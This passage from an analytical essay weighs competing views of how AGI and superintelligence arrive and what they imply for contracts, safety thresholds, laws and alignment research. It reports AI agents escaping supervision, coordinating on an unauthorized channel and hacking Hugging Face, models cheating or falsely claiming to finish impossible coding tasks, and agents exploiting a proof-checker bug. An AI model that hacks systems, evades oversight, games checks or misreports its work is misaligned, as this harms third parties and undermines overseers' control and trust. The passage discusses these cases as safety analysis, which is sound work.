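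The forecasting methods are probably not independent, because forecasters read each other's work and react to the same new models. Kokotajlo, for example, chose a slower growth rate in August partly out of respect for two other researchers' opinions. Agreement between the methods is therefore probably weaker evidence than people who treat the methods as independent assume.

AGI forecasters most lack past results to learn from. Weather forecasters can check thousands of past predictions, but AGI hasn't clearly arrived even once, so nobody knows whose probabilities to trust. Benchmarks often stop being useful within two years. Few outsiders test the most influential models, and the public can't continuously track what companies' unreleased systems can do. Sarma and colleagues find that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because people with similar training still reach very different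 conclusions from the same data.

They recommend more conditional questions, which ask how a forecast would change under different policies or levels of investment. Similar questions could fill the gap in the parallel view. A forecaster could give two dates for when AI will learn an ordinary job as well as the median person, one assuming that AI becomes a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and one assuming that it doesn't. The difference between the dates would show how strongly the forecaster thinks the two abilities are linked. The AI Futures forecasts are already conditional in another way, because since August they have assumed that AI advances as fast as technically feasible.

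### Observations that would favor each view

Sarma and colleagues suggest that people should reconsider long timelines if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. Either event would show fast progress, but neither would reveal much about whether AGI comes before superintelligence, because neither involves comparing AI's strong abilities with its weak ones.

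The sequential view would gain support if research sped up only modestly until developers fixed AI's last major weakness, perhaps continual learning, and then became several times faster. It would also gain support if AI spent years matching the median person at almost everything but couldn't outdo groups of experts. The acceleration at Anthropic already counts somewhat against the strong version of this view, in which serious acceleration requires AGI.

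The best evidence for the continuum view would be a successful prediction about something AI is currently weak at. For example, someone could use Epoch's index to predict when AI will learn an ordinary job as well as the median person, and publish the date in advance. If several predictions like this came true, and progress didn't slow near the human level, a single scale would be a good guide to the order in which AGI and superintelligence will arrive.

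Under the parallel view, some abilities, such as mathematics, will arrive earlier than forecast, and others, such as learning on the job, will arrive later. The November forecast provides a test. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 but AI is still worse than the median person at learning an ordinary job in 2030, breadth and depth are largely separate. If TED-AI follows the AI researcher within months, either strong coupling or a single scale could explain it. Telling these apart would require checking whether the weak abilities were already catching up on schedule or improved only once the AI researcher started working on them.

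## What each view implies for laws, agreements and company safety rules

A law or contract has to take effect at a definite point, even when forecasts give only a range of dates. Some agreements have terms that take effect when AGI is declared to have arrived, which makes sense if AGI is a distinct stage, as the sequential view holds. Most company safety rules take effect when an AI system becomes dangerously good at one thing, such as hacking. This fits the parallel view, because the rules apply whatever the system's other abilities are. Other proposals would ban companies from building superintelligence, which assumes that people can tell when they are getting close and will have time to stop.

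### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The best-known AGI trigger was in a commercial contract. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft would have no commercial rights to an AGI. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations because people in the industry thought AGI was a fantasy.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. According to VentureBeat, that decision by six board members would cut Microsoft off from the new system. They had only the definition in OpenAI's charter to guide them, and it doesn't specify which work is "economically valuable" or how to measure whether AI does it better than people.

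The companies later agreed on a more concrete test. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report that AGI would require systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test had little to do with generality. A superhuman trading program might pass it, while an AGI with ten equally good competitors might fail because competition kept its price down. The test also left room for argument, since OpenAI could claim it was able to make $100 billion long before it had done so.

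The clause became a source of conflict once AGI began to seem achievable. According to OODA Loop, OpenAI executives, including Sam Altman, believed they could soon declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it. Each side's opinion matched its financial interest. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration.

In October 2025, the companies revised their agreement so that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). They also reduced the consequences of a verified declaration, and six months later they removed AGI from the main terms.

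| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The technology writer M.G. Siegler called the board's old power a huge conflict of interest, but wondered how a panel could define AGI when nobody else can. He is right on both points, because independent experts are less biased but still need a definition to work from. The companies also agreed on a limit on computing power, which is much easier to check. It would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop its own AGI before a declaration.

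In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms without mentioning AGI, and said that its payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same.

Fletcher and Khan, who discuss the clause as if it were still in force, argue that such a threshold may reward delay, vagueness or shifting definitions. Under the contract, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early. But if a safety law imposed inspections and restrictions after a declaration, every developer would have a reason to deny that it had built AGI. A panel would then need its own tests and access to unreleased models.

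Two companies with billions of dollars at stake eventually preferred fixed dates to a judgment on whether AGI had been reached. Dates work well for payments, which have to end at some point, but they are much less useful for safety, because the danger depends on what AI can do.

### Danger before AGI

Rules triggered by AGI may also take effect too late. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* points out that an expert who wants to make a new bioweapon only needs a model that is good at biology. A model also needs only narrow skills to enable a large cyberattack or help an amateur build a dirty bomb. Because AI abilities are uneven, Transformer expects the first risks to society as a whole to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

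In the three-domain example, a law triggered by AGI under the every-domain rule would take effect a year after AI matched a large group of expert programmers. If AI's ability to learn on the job improved half as fast, the delay would be three years, even though that ability may be unrelated to the danger.

Transformer's argument is strongest when a person does what the model can't. A biological attack also involves buying materials, working in a laboratory and avoiding the police, which a malicious expert can do but a model that is good only at biology can't. The danger therefore depends on who can use the model, so companies and governments can reduce it by restricting access.

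Without such a person, an AI would need a wider range of abilities. Transformer accepts that some risks, such as loss of control over AI, depend on AGI, but this may concede too much. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* mentions that Anthropic has also disclosed cases of its agents hacking other companies. These incidents were much less serious than a permanent loss of control, which would probably require AI that could keep itself running against human opposition. But they show that AI can temporarily escape supervision without being an AGI by most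 definitions.

A defender of AGI triggers could reply that policies can use other triggers as well. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing the evidence to suit the policy. Security measures should respond to abilities that change a particular risk, such as the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, while help for workers can respond to actual job losses, and neither has to wait for AGI. A declaration of AGI could still serve as a backstop for dangers that come from a system's breadth, if the rules for narrower dangers were already in place.

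### How company thresholds work

Leading AI companies base their safety frameworks on this idea. A company chooses a few serious risks and describes the level of ability at which a model would pose each one. It tests new models against those levels and has to add safeguards if a model reaches one.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. A model that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous even if nobody outside the company can use it.

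In its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Critical is the highest threshold, but OpenAI still began releasing the model two days later, with restricted access. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. OpenAI had begun to tighten its internal controls in August, when it said only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. An advantage of capability thresholds is that a company can act on a suspicion about one ability without settling whether the model is an AGI.

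Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon, and the second covers helping more capable groups make new kinds that could do far more damage. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, as past the first threshold but not the second. It therefore uses safeguards such as classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Neither threshold requires Anthropic to judge the model's abilities unrelated to weapons.

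Companies write these rules, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean, so the rules are only as strict as the companies make them. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Even a clear threshold can have little effect if the company can change what happens when a model crosses it.

The US government has also tried a capability test. In June 2026, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). According to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, government agencies will develop a secret benchmark, which the National Security Agency (NSA) will use to decide whether a new model counts as a "frontier model". Developers who join the voluntary scheme can ask in advance whether a model is likely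 to qualify. Secrecy makes it harder for companies to train their models specifically for the benchmark, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the benchmark measures one dangerous ability, such as hacking, or general ability.

### Dangerous combinations

Testing abilities one at a time can miss a danger that comes from several of them together. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a cyberattack has three steps, success at each is independent of the others, and safeguards apply only to a model that succeeds at least 90% of the time on at least one step.

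| Model | Finding a flaw | Tricking an employee | Avoiding detection | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 34% |

The rule applies to model A but not to model B, although B completes about 36 times as many attacks. A rule triggered by one outstanding ability can fail to cover a system with a broad range of good but not outstanding abilities, which is the reverse of the problem with AGI triggers.

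Companies can deal with this example by testing the whole attack. OpenAI's definition of the Critical level partly covers this, since a model can qualify by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. But testers have to think of a combination before they can test it, and ten abilities already form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The attack on Hugging Face also depended on hundreds of agents working together, which a test of one agent's hacking skill wouldn't have revealed. A company that tests its own model may also not learn what the model can do when a customer connects it to another company's agents.

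Skill at AI research is a special case, because it could improve many other abilities. OpenAI's framework places a model at the Critical level for self-improvement if it can fully automate AI research. A model also qualifies if it makes possible a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. A model could reach this level without being an AGI. If abilities are strongly coupled, this is probably the most important threshold, since crossing it could soon push models past the others.

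### Compute and revenue thresholds in law

Lawmakers often classify models by the computing power used to train them instead of testing their abilities. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also apply the same rules to models below the threshold.

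Developers can estimate the total before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. Doubling the data would put it well over.

Compute thresholds fit the continuum view because they are based on the assumption that models become more capable, and more dangerous, along a single scale as training grows. They are easy to apply but become outdated as algorithms improve. If efficiency improves threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, developers can match the performance of a 10^25-operation model two years later with a ninth of the computing power, and the presumption would no longer apply to the new model.

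Illinois's SB 315 uses thresholds for both compute and revenue, as does California's SB 53, a 2025 law. The strictest duties in SB 53 apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue threshold spares universities and start-ups the cost of complying with rules meant for large companies. But revenue doesn't measure what a company's model can do, so a small laboratory with a dangerous model could escape the strictest duties.

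The EU's rules have a different gap. They apply to general-purpose models, so a specialized biology model could fall outside them even if it were better than any person at designing viruses. The Commission's power to add smaller models doesn't close this gap, since those models must also be general-purpose. Compute thresholds are a reasonable way to choose which models to examine more closely, but a poor substitute for examining them.

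### A prohibition on superintelligence

Some people want a limit on superintelligence itself. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and other technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people have signed since.

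The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Under this definition, the prohibition wouldn't apply to a narrow superhuman system such as AlphaFold or to an AGI at the level of a median person, so companies could keep improving both.

The plan therefore depends on the time between AGI and ASI. In the three-domain example, the gap was three years without coupling and nine months with the strongest coupling. The EU AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. If lawmakers waited for AGI before starting on a prohibition, and worked at that speed, it would take effect after ASI arrived, even with the three-year gap. If the first AGI were already an ASI, there would be no gap, and a ban would have to stop developers before they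 reached AGI.

The usual objection is that nobody has a test for superintelligence. No regulator could run the ten-year contest with experts that Genewein and colleagues imagine. Testing a finished system would also be too late, since the aim is to prevent anyone from building it. A developer could also claim to be building a very good research assistant rather than a superintelligence.

Supporters can answer that a law could restrict the steps that lead to superintelligence, such as very large training runs or fully automated AI research, without having to measure superintelligence itself. This is a good answer, but it changes the proposal. The prohibition would then depend on compute or capability thresholds, which have their own weaknesses, and it would also stop some harmless projects.

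### Aguirre's proposal

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, worked out a more detailed version in his 2025 essay Keep the Future Human. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, for example, is highly capable in its field but neither general nor autonomous, while a self-driving car is autonomous but can't do much besides drive. He proposes stricter rules for systems that are strong in more of the three qualities, with the heaviest legal liability for developers of systems strong in all three.

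In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Aguirre defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts, and compares it to a large group of experts combined into one system. He doesn't base the rules on a "human level" because, he argues, people differ too much for there to be one, and AI's abilities are too uneven to match it anyway. Full AGI would be far more capable than the median person, so the limit he proposes falls somewhere between AGI and ASI as most of the literature uses the terms.

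He would also cap computation at 10^27 operations for training a system and 10^20 operations per second for running it. The second cap is roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do at full speed. A cluster of that size would reach the training cap in about 116 days.

This addresses some of the problems of single-capability thresholds, because it is based on a dangerous combination and doesn't need a complete list of dangerous skills. The caps also give regulators something to measure. But if efficiency triples every year, a training run at the cap would achieve ten times as much after about two years, so governments would have to keep lowering it. They would also have to decide what counts as one system, because a group of agents could work together while each stayed below the limit for running a system.

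Autonomy is difficult to regulate too, because people can add it after training. A customer can turn a chatbot into an agent by giving it tools and running it in a loop, without changing the model. Aguirre's approach is weakest on the danger that Transformer stresses. A biology model strong only in intelligence would face lighter rules than a system strong in all three qualities, though a malicious expert could supply the missing autonomy and generality.

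### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, it doesn't limit superintelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
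- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process.

The one-page accord doesn't appear to define "super intelligence" or "frontier model". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) and several news outlets describe the text in detail without mentioning a definition of either term. The accord's commitments resemble the companies' existing rules for particular dangers, but they don't set a threshold at which a company must stop.

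An executive order that Trump signed the same day directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the two terms mean the same thing, and that the order doesn't change any statute. The statutory definition of AI includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A program that recommends films could therefore count as "super intelligence" in a federal document, and a ban on superintelligence would cover nearly all AI if the term were read this way.

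The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a new definition, which would change the law only if Congress adopted it. Trump has said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, will soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Neither the White House nor the agency immediately explained what this would involve. If companies have to call today's AI "super intelligence", it will be harder to write a clear rule about anything more advanced.

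This accord needs a precise definition of superintelligence less than a prohibition would, because companies can audit their current models without agreeing on what superintelligence is. The vague standards for those audits are a bigger problem. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord also isn't legally binding, but its text leaves open whether the commitments could become law.

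The government may also require AI laboratories to report security incidents. In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to report on the risks of AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's charter proposes examining whether laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. The duty would apply whenever such an incident happened, so nobody would first have to decide whether the system was an AGI or an ASI. It would help governments learn from small incidents, but it wouldn't prevent a disaster that happened without smaller incidents first.

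## What each view implies for where safety effort goes

Reporting incidents won't prevent a disaster if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI system safe. Much of the research on this problem is about alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. On the sequential view, researchers can leave the hardest part, aligning a superintelligence, until they have an AGI to help them, but on the parallel view some abilities become dangerous before that help is available.

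### Using AI to align stronger AI

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a typical version of the sequential plan:

1. People build an AI agent that can do alignment research, and confirm that it isn't scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own.
2. People and the agent study the next, slightly more capable agent and estimate how likely it is to be scheming.
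3. If the risk looks low enough, the new agent joins the research on its own successor.
4. People delegate more of the work each time, and hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform them at every relevant task.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the AI this plan needs an "alignment MVP", short for minimum viable product. It would safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP and finish sooner with its help. The plan might work even if people could never align a superintelligence by themselves. Carlsmith worries most about a future in which AI speeds up research on AI capabilities while safety still depends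 on slow, scarce human labor.

The plan relies on research being easier to check than to do. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave this as a reason for optimism in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours.

### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, soon led the best-known attempt at the plan. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To make this researcher trustworthy, the team would use AI to help people judge its answers, automate the search for bad behavior and suspicious internal processes, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the team's methods caught them. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had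 secured at the time of the announcement.

The programme lasted less than a year. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024, Fortune) cites half a dozen unnamed sources who said the team never got close to 20% and managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One source said nobody had specified how to count the 20%, so it could have meant 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's questions.

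The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the team ended long before anyone could learn whether the plan worked. Its history is therefore better evidence about whether companies keep their promises than about whether the plan would have worked.

### The automated alignment experiment

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley, have since tested part of the idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure in small, publicly available models.

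| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in a disguised form |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says something under pressure that it otherwise treats as false |
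| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a proxy for the goal instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the earlier results, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

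gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 57%. A method that left any benchmark unimproved would score zero. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

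The agents found successful methods for all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also beat the original models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and still helped when researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, while the people received $150. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

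The comparison favors the agents, because they could see a score and try again, whereas the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and avoided damaging the model's other abilities, which is not that surprising for a first attempt. The AI's figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. In Anthropic's most striking comparison, AI closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%, but this sets the AI's best method against the average human idea. The AI outperformed the best human idea by only 20%. Chen and colleagues see the test as support for a division of labor rather than as a direct contest. In their view, people would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for methods, and people would refine what the agents find.

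In the part of the experiment closest to the sequential plan, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, aligned a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet got it to 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the two models were only two points apart on Epoch's capability index, a gap of about seven weeks at 15 points a year. Sonnet was also optimizing for this kind of audit, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the results on unseen benchmarks.

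Chen and colleagues say their results cover only failures that existing tests can measure, and may not carry over to research that is hard to judge. They didn't check whether the improvements last after extensive training on other tasks. The methods may have damaged abilities that nobody tested, and stronger human researchers might have done better. The agents can't work on failures that are too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

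### Whether methods transfer to stronger systems

An alignment method could work on every system people can check and then fail on the first one they can't. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can currently test these methods reliably only on models weaker than people. Misalignment in these models is often easy to catch because they write down their intentions or deceive people in obvious ways.

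Methods don't always transfer even between today's models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weak model's answers. The weak model stood in for people supervising a superintelligence. The copies closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak model and the best the strong one could do, while two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. But when Anthropic tried the copies' best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, it found no statistically significant improvement.

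That was one method and a simple test, so the problem may not be general. The later methods transferred better, perhaps because each had to work on several benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimize for a single benchmark, the results didn't generalize. Still, people can read and grade the answers of a model 4.7 times as large, and they may not be able to do the same for a superintelligence.

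The usual reply is that each generation can be only slightly more capable than the last, so the methods never have to handle a large jump in capability. But the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If each safety assessment had a 95% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the chance that ten in a row were right would be only about 60%. The errors may also have a common cause. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find no sign of scheming but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

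Leike, who now works at Anthropic, replies differently in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He argues that researchers can avoid having to align a superintelligence directly if they have an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. In his view, they can check its work because alignment is their field, and if they could find a way to align a superintelligence, so could this AI. He admits that aligning superhuman systems is still unsolved, and that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on tasks that are hard to judge.

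His argument is much stronger on the sequential view than on the parallel one. He assumes an AI researcher close to the human level in every relevant skill, so people can follow all of its work. If AI stays as uneven as it is now, the first system with adequate research judgment may write code and mathematics far beyond what its supervisors can understand. Automatic checks of proofs and programs would help, but they can't show whether a correct proof addresses the right question.

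Leike also notes that he had feared scaling up reinforcement learning would make models deceptive, but during 2025 models from several companies became more aligned, as measured by Anthropic's automated audits. This is good evidence that alignment methods can keep up with moderate gains in ability. But six months after he wrote this in January 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so better audit results for single models don't rule out problems when models act in groups.

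### Safeguards and judgment on the parallel view

On the parallel view, the first priority is to protect people against abilities that are already superhuman. Company capability thresholds can determine when a model needs safeguards, but someone still has to develop those safeguards. Restricting access mostly delays misuse, because the same abilities keep getting cheaper to run. Fixing the weaknesses an attacker would exploit gives longer-lasting protection, as when AI drafts repairs for security flaws in Linux. To reduce the risk from AI persuasion, a website might limit how fast and how much an AI can write, since AI's advantage over people seems to come from volume.

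The next priority is finding ways to judge work that people can't check. This is urgent even without a superintelligence, because AI already produces such work. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks that lack clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a real one. If developers train an AI on human approval of such judgments, most of the remaining errors will be ones that people don't notice.

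AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, a research agent might put the word "scheming" in the filename of a test for scheming, revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Other errors are more familiar. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time.

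One approach is to break a difficult judgment into easier ones. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person has to judge only the point on which their disagreement depends. But some of the smaller questions may still need expert judgment, and the answers are hard to combine when they share assumptions. Carlsmith doubts that such techniques would let ordinary online workers evaluate new research in string theory. Researchers can test these techniques now by giving non-experts AI help with an expert's task and comparing their verdicts with the expert's.

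*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that, for the most general kind of AI architecture, no procedure can always decide whether a system is aligned. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out checking a particular system, especially one that developers have designed to be easy to check.

### The evaluation problem and groups of agents

Better judgment is also necessary for AI progress itself. Genewein and colleagues list the "evaluation problem" among the possible bottlenecks between AGI and ASI. It develops roughly like this:

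1. Developers give a group of agents a goal, an automatic test of success and a lot of computing power.
2. The agents run out of ordinary ways to raise their score and start trying unusual ones, sometimes coordinating through channels that nobody intended them to use.
3. The people who designed the test mainly planned for behavior they expected, so some unexpected methods get high scores even though they are useless or dangerous.
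4. If developers keep improving the agents according to these scores, progress stalls or goes in the wrong direction.
5. Above the human level, people are less likely to notice, because they have no human solutions to compare with and can't review the work fast enough.

More searching makes a flawed test less reliable. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the test and gets a perfect score. The chance of this happening at least once is 1% in 10 attempts, 63% in 1,000, and nearly 100% in 10,000. A test that is good enough for one agent's occasional attempts can therefore be useless for a large group of agents.

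Groups can also spread a bad method quickly. Genewein and colleagues describe a study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), in which agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. But some agents, without being told to, pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think the objectors could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to punish cheaters or call in the researchers.

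This is encouraging, but it is only one simulation, and agents that report cheating could be persuaded not to or could join in. Cutting off communication would be a simpler safeguard, but the agents would probably achieve less. In the August experiment, agents working on sycophancy closed 23% of the gap when they could read each other's results and 17% when they couldn't, though Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. Developers therefore need to test agents in groups, particularly if AGI first appears as a patchwork of agents.

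Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways to build tests for superhuman systems. AI could keep generating new benchmarks, though nobody knows how to cover general intelligence with a finite set of generated tests. Developers could also measure progress on open-ended goals such as scientific discovery, but discoveries are too rare to give quick feedback. Keeping the systems safe during this process is a separate open problem.

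### Alignment research before general judgment

AI doesn't need general judgment to help with the parts of alignment research that people know how to measure. Carlsmith distinguishes work that aims to raise a number, ordinary science that makes testable predictions, and conceptual research that people can evaluate only by thinking about it. The experiments of April and August are strong evidence about the first kind, but they provide little evidence about conceptual research, such as checking whether a safety argument has overlooked a type of danger.

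Anthropic suggests that AI can make up for poor research taste by trying a huge number of ideas. The bottleneck would then be checking results rather than thinking of ideas. The August results fit this, since human ideas didn't help the agents. But people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks, which took much of the judgment out of the task.

AI also helps with routine work. According to Leike, by early 2026 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and doing most of the AI transcript reading. In an informal poll, managers of alignment teams at Anthropic said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This implies they thought the tools made each remaining person at least 11–33% more productive, which is useful but far less than an automated researcher would provide. A reader of Leike's essay objects that routine tasks are full of small judgments,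 such as which results to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can check each one separately.

A more worrying possibility is that AI will speed up capability research more than alignment research. Suppose AI instantly does all the work that people can measure, and that this work makes up 90% of capability research but only half of alignment research. By the bottleneck formula, capability research would become ten times as fast and alignment research only twice as fast. These percentages are invented, but Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to improve more slowly, because some failures may appear only after agents have worked for days. Carlsmith proposes using AI first on the alignment research that people can test, including experiments on better ways to judge the rest.

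### An illustrative budget

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the choice between the two views affects spending. A funder can afford one of two projects. Preparing for AI-assisted alignment cuts the risk of a catastrophe by 4 percentage points if the stages are sequential and by 1 if progress is parallel. Immediate safeguards for particular domains cut it by 2 and 3 points. If p is the probability that the stages are sequential, the expected reductions are:

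preparation: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

safeguards: 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p

| Probability of sequential stages | Preparation | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.75 points | 2.75 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 75% | 3.25 points | 2.25 points |

The two projects are equally good at a probability of 50%. In practice, the first million dollars spent on either would probably do more than the tenth, so an unsure funder would split the money.

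The result changes if some of the work can wait. Suppose the funder can pay for one project this year and the other next year, and still thinks the two views are equally likely. If a year's delay halves the value of the safeguards but doesn't affect preparation, doing safeguards first gives a total reduction of 5 points, and doing them second gives 3.75. Safeguards should then come first however likely each view is, because only they lose value by waiting. If delay instead halves the value of preparation and reduces the value of the safeguards by a fifth, preparation should come first, because that order gives 4.5 points and the reverse gives 3.75. Delaying the second project also gives the funder time to learn which view is right, and to drop that project if something else looks better.

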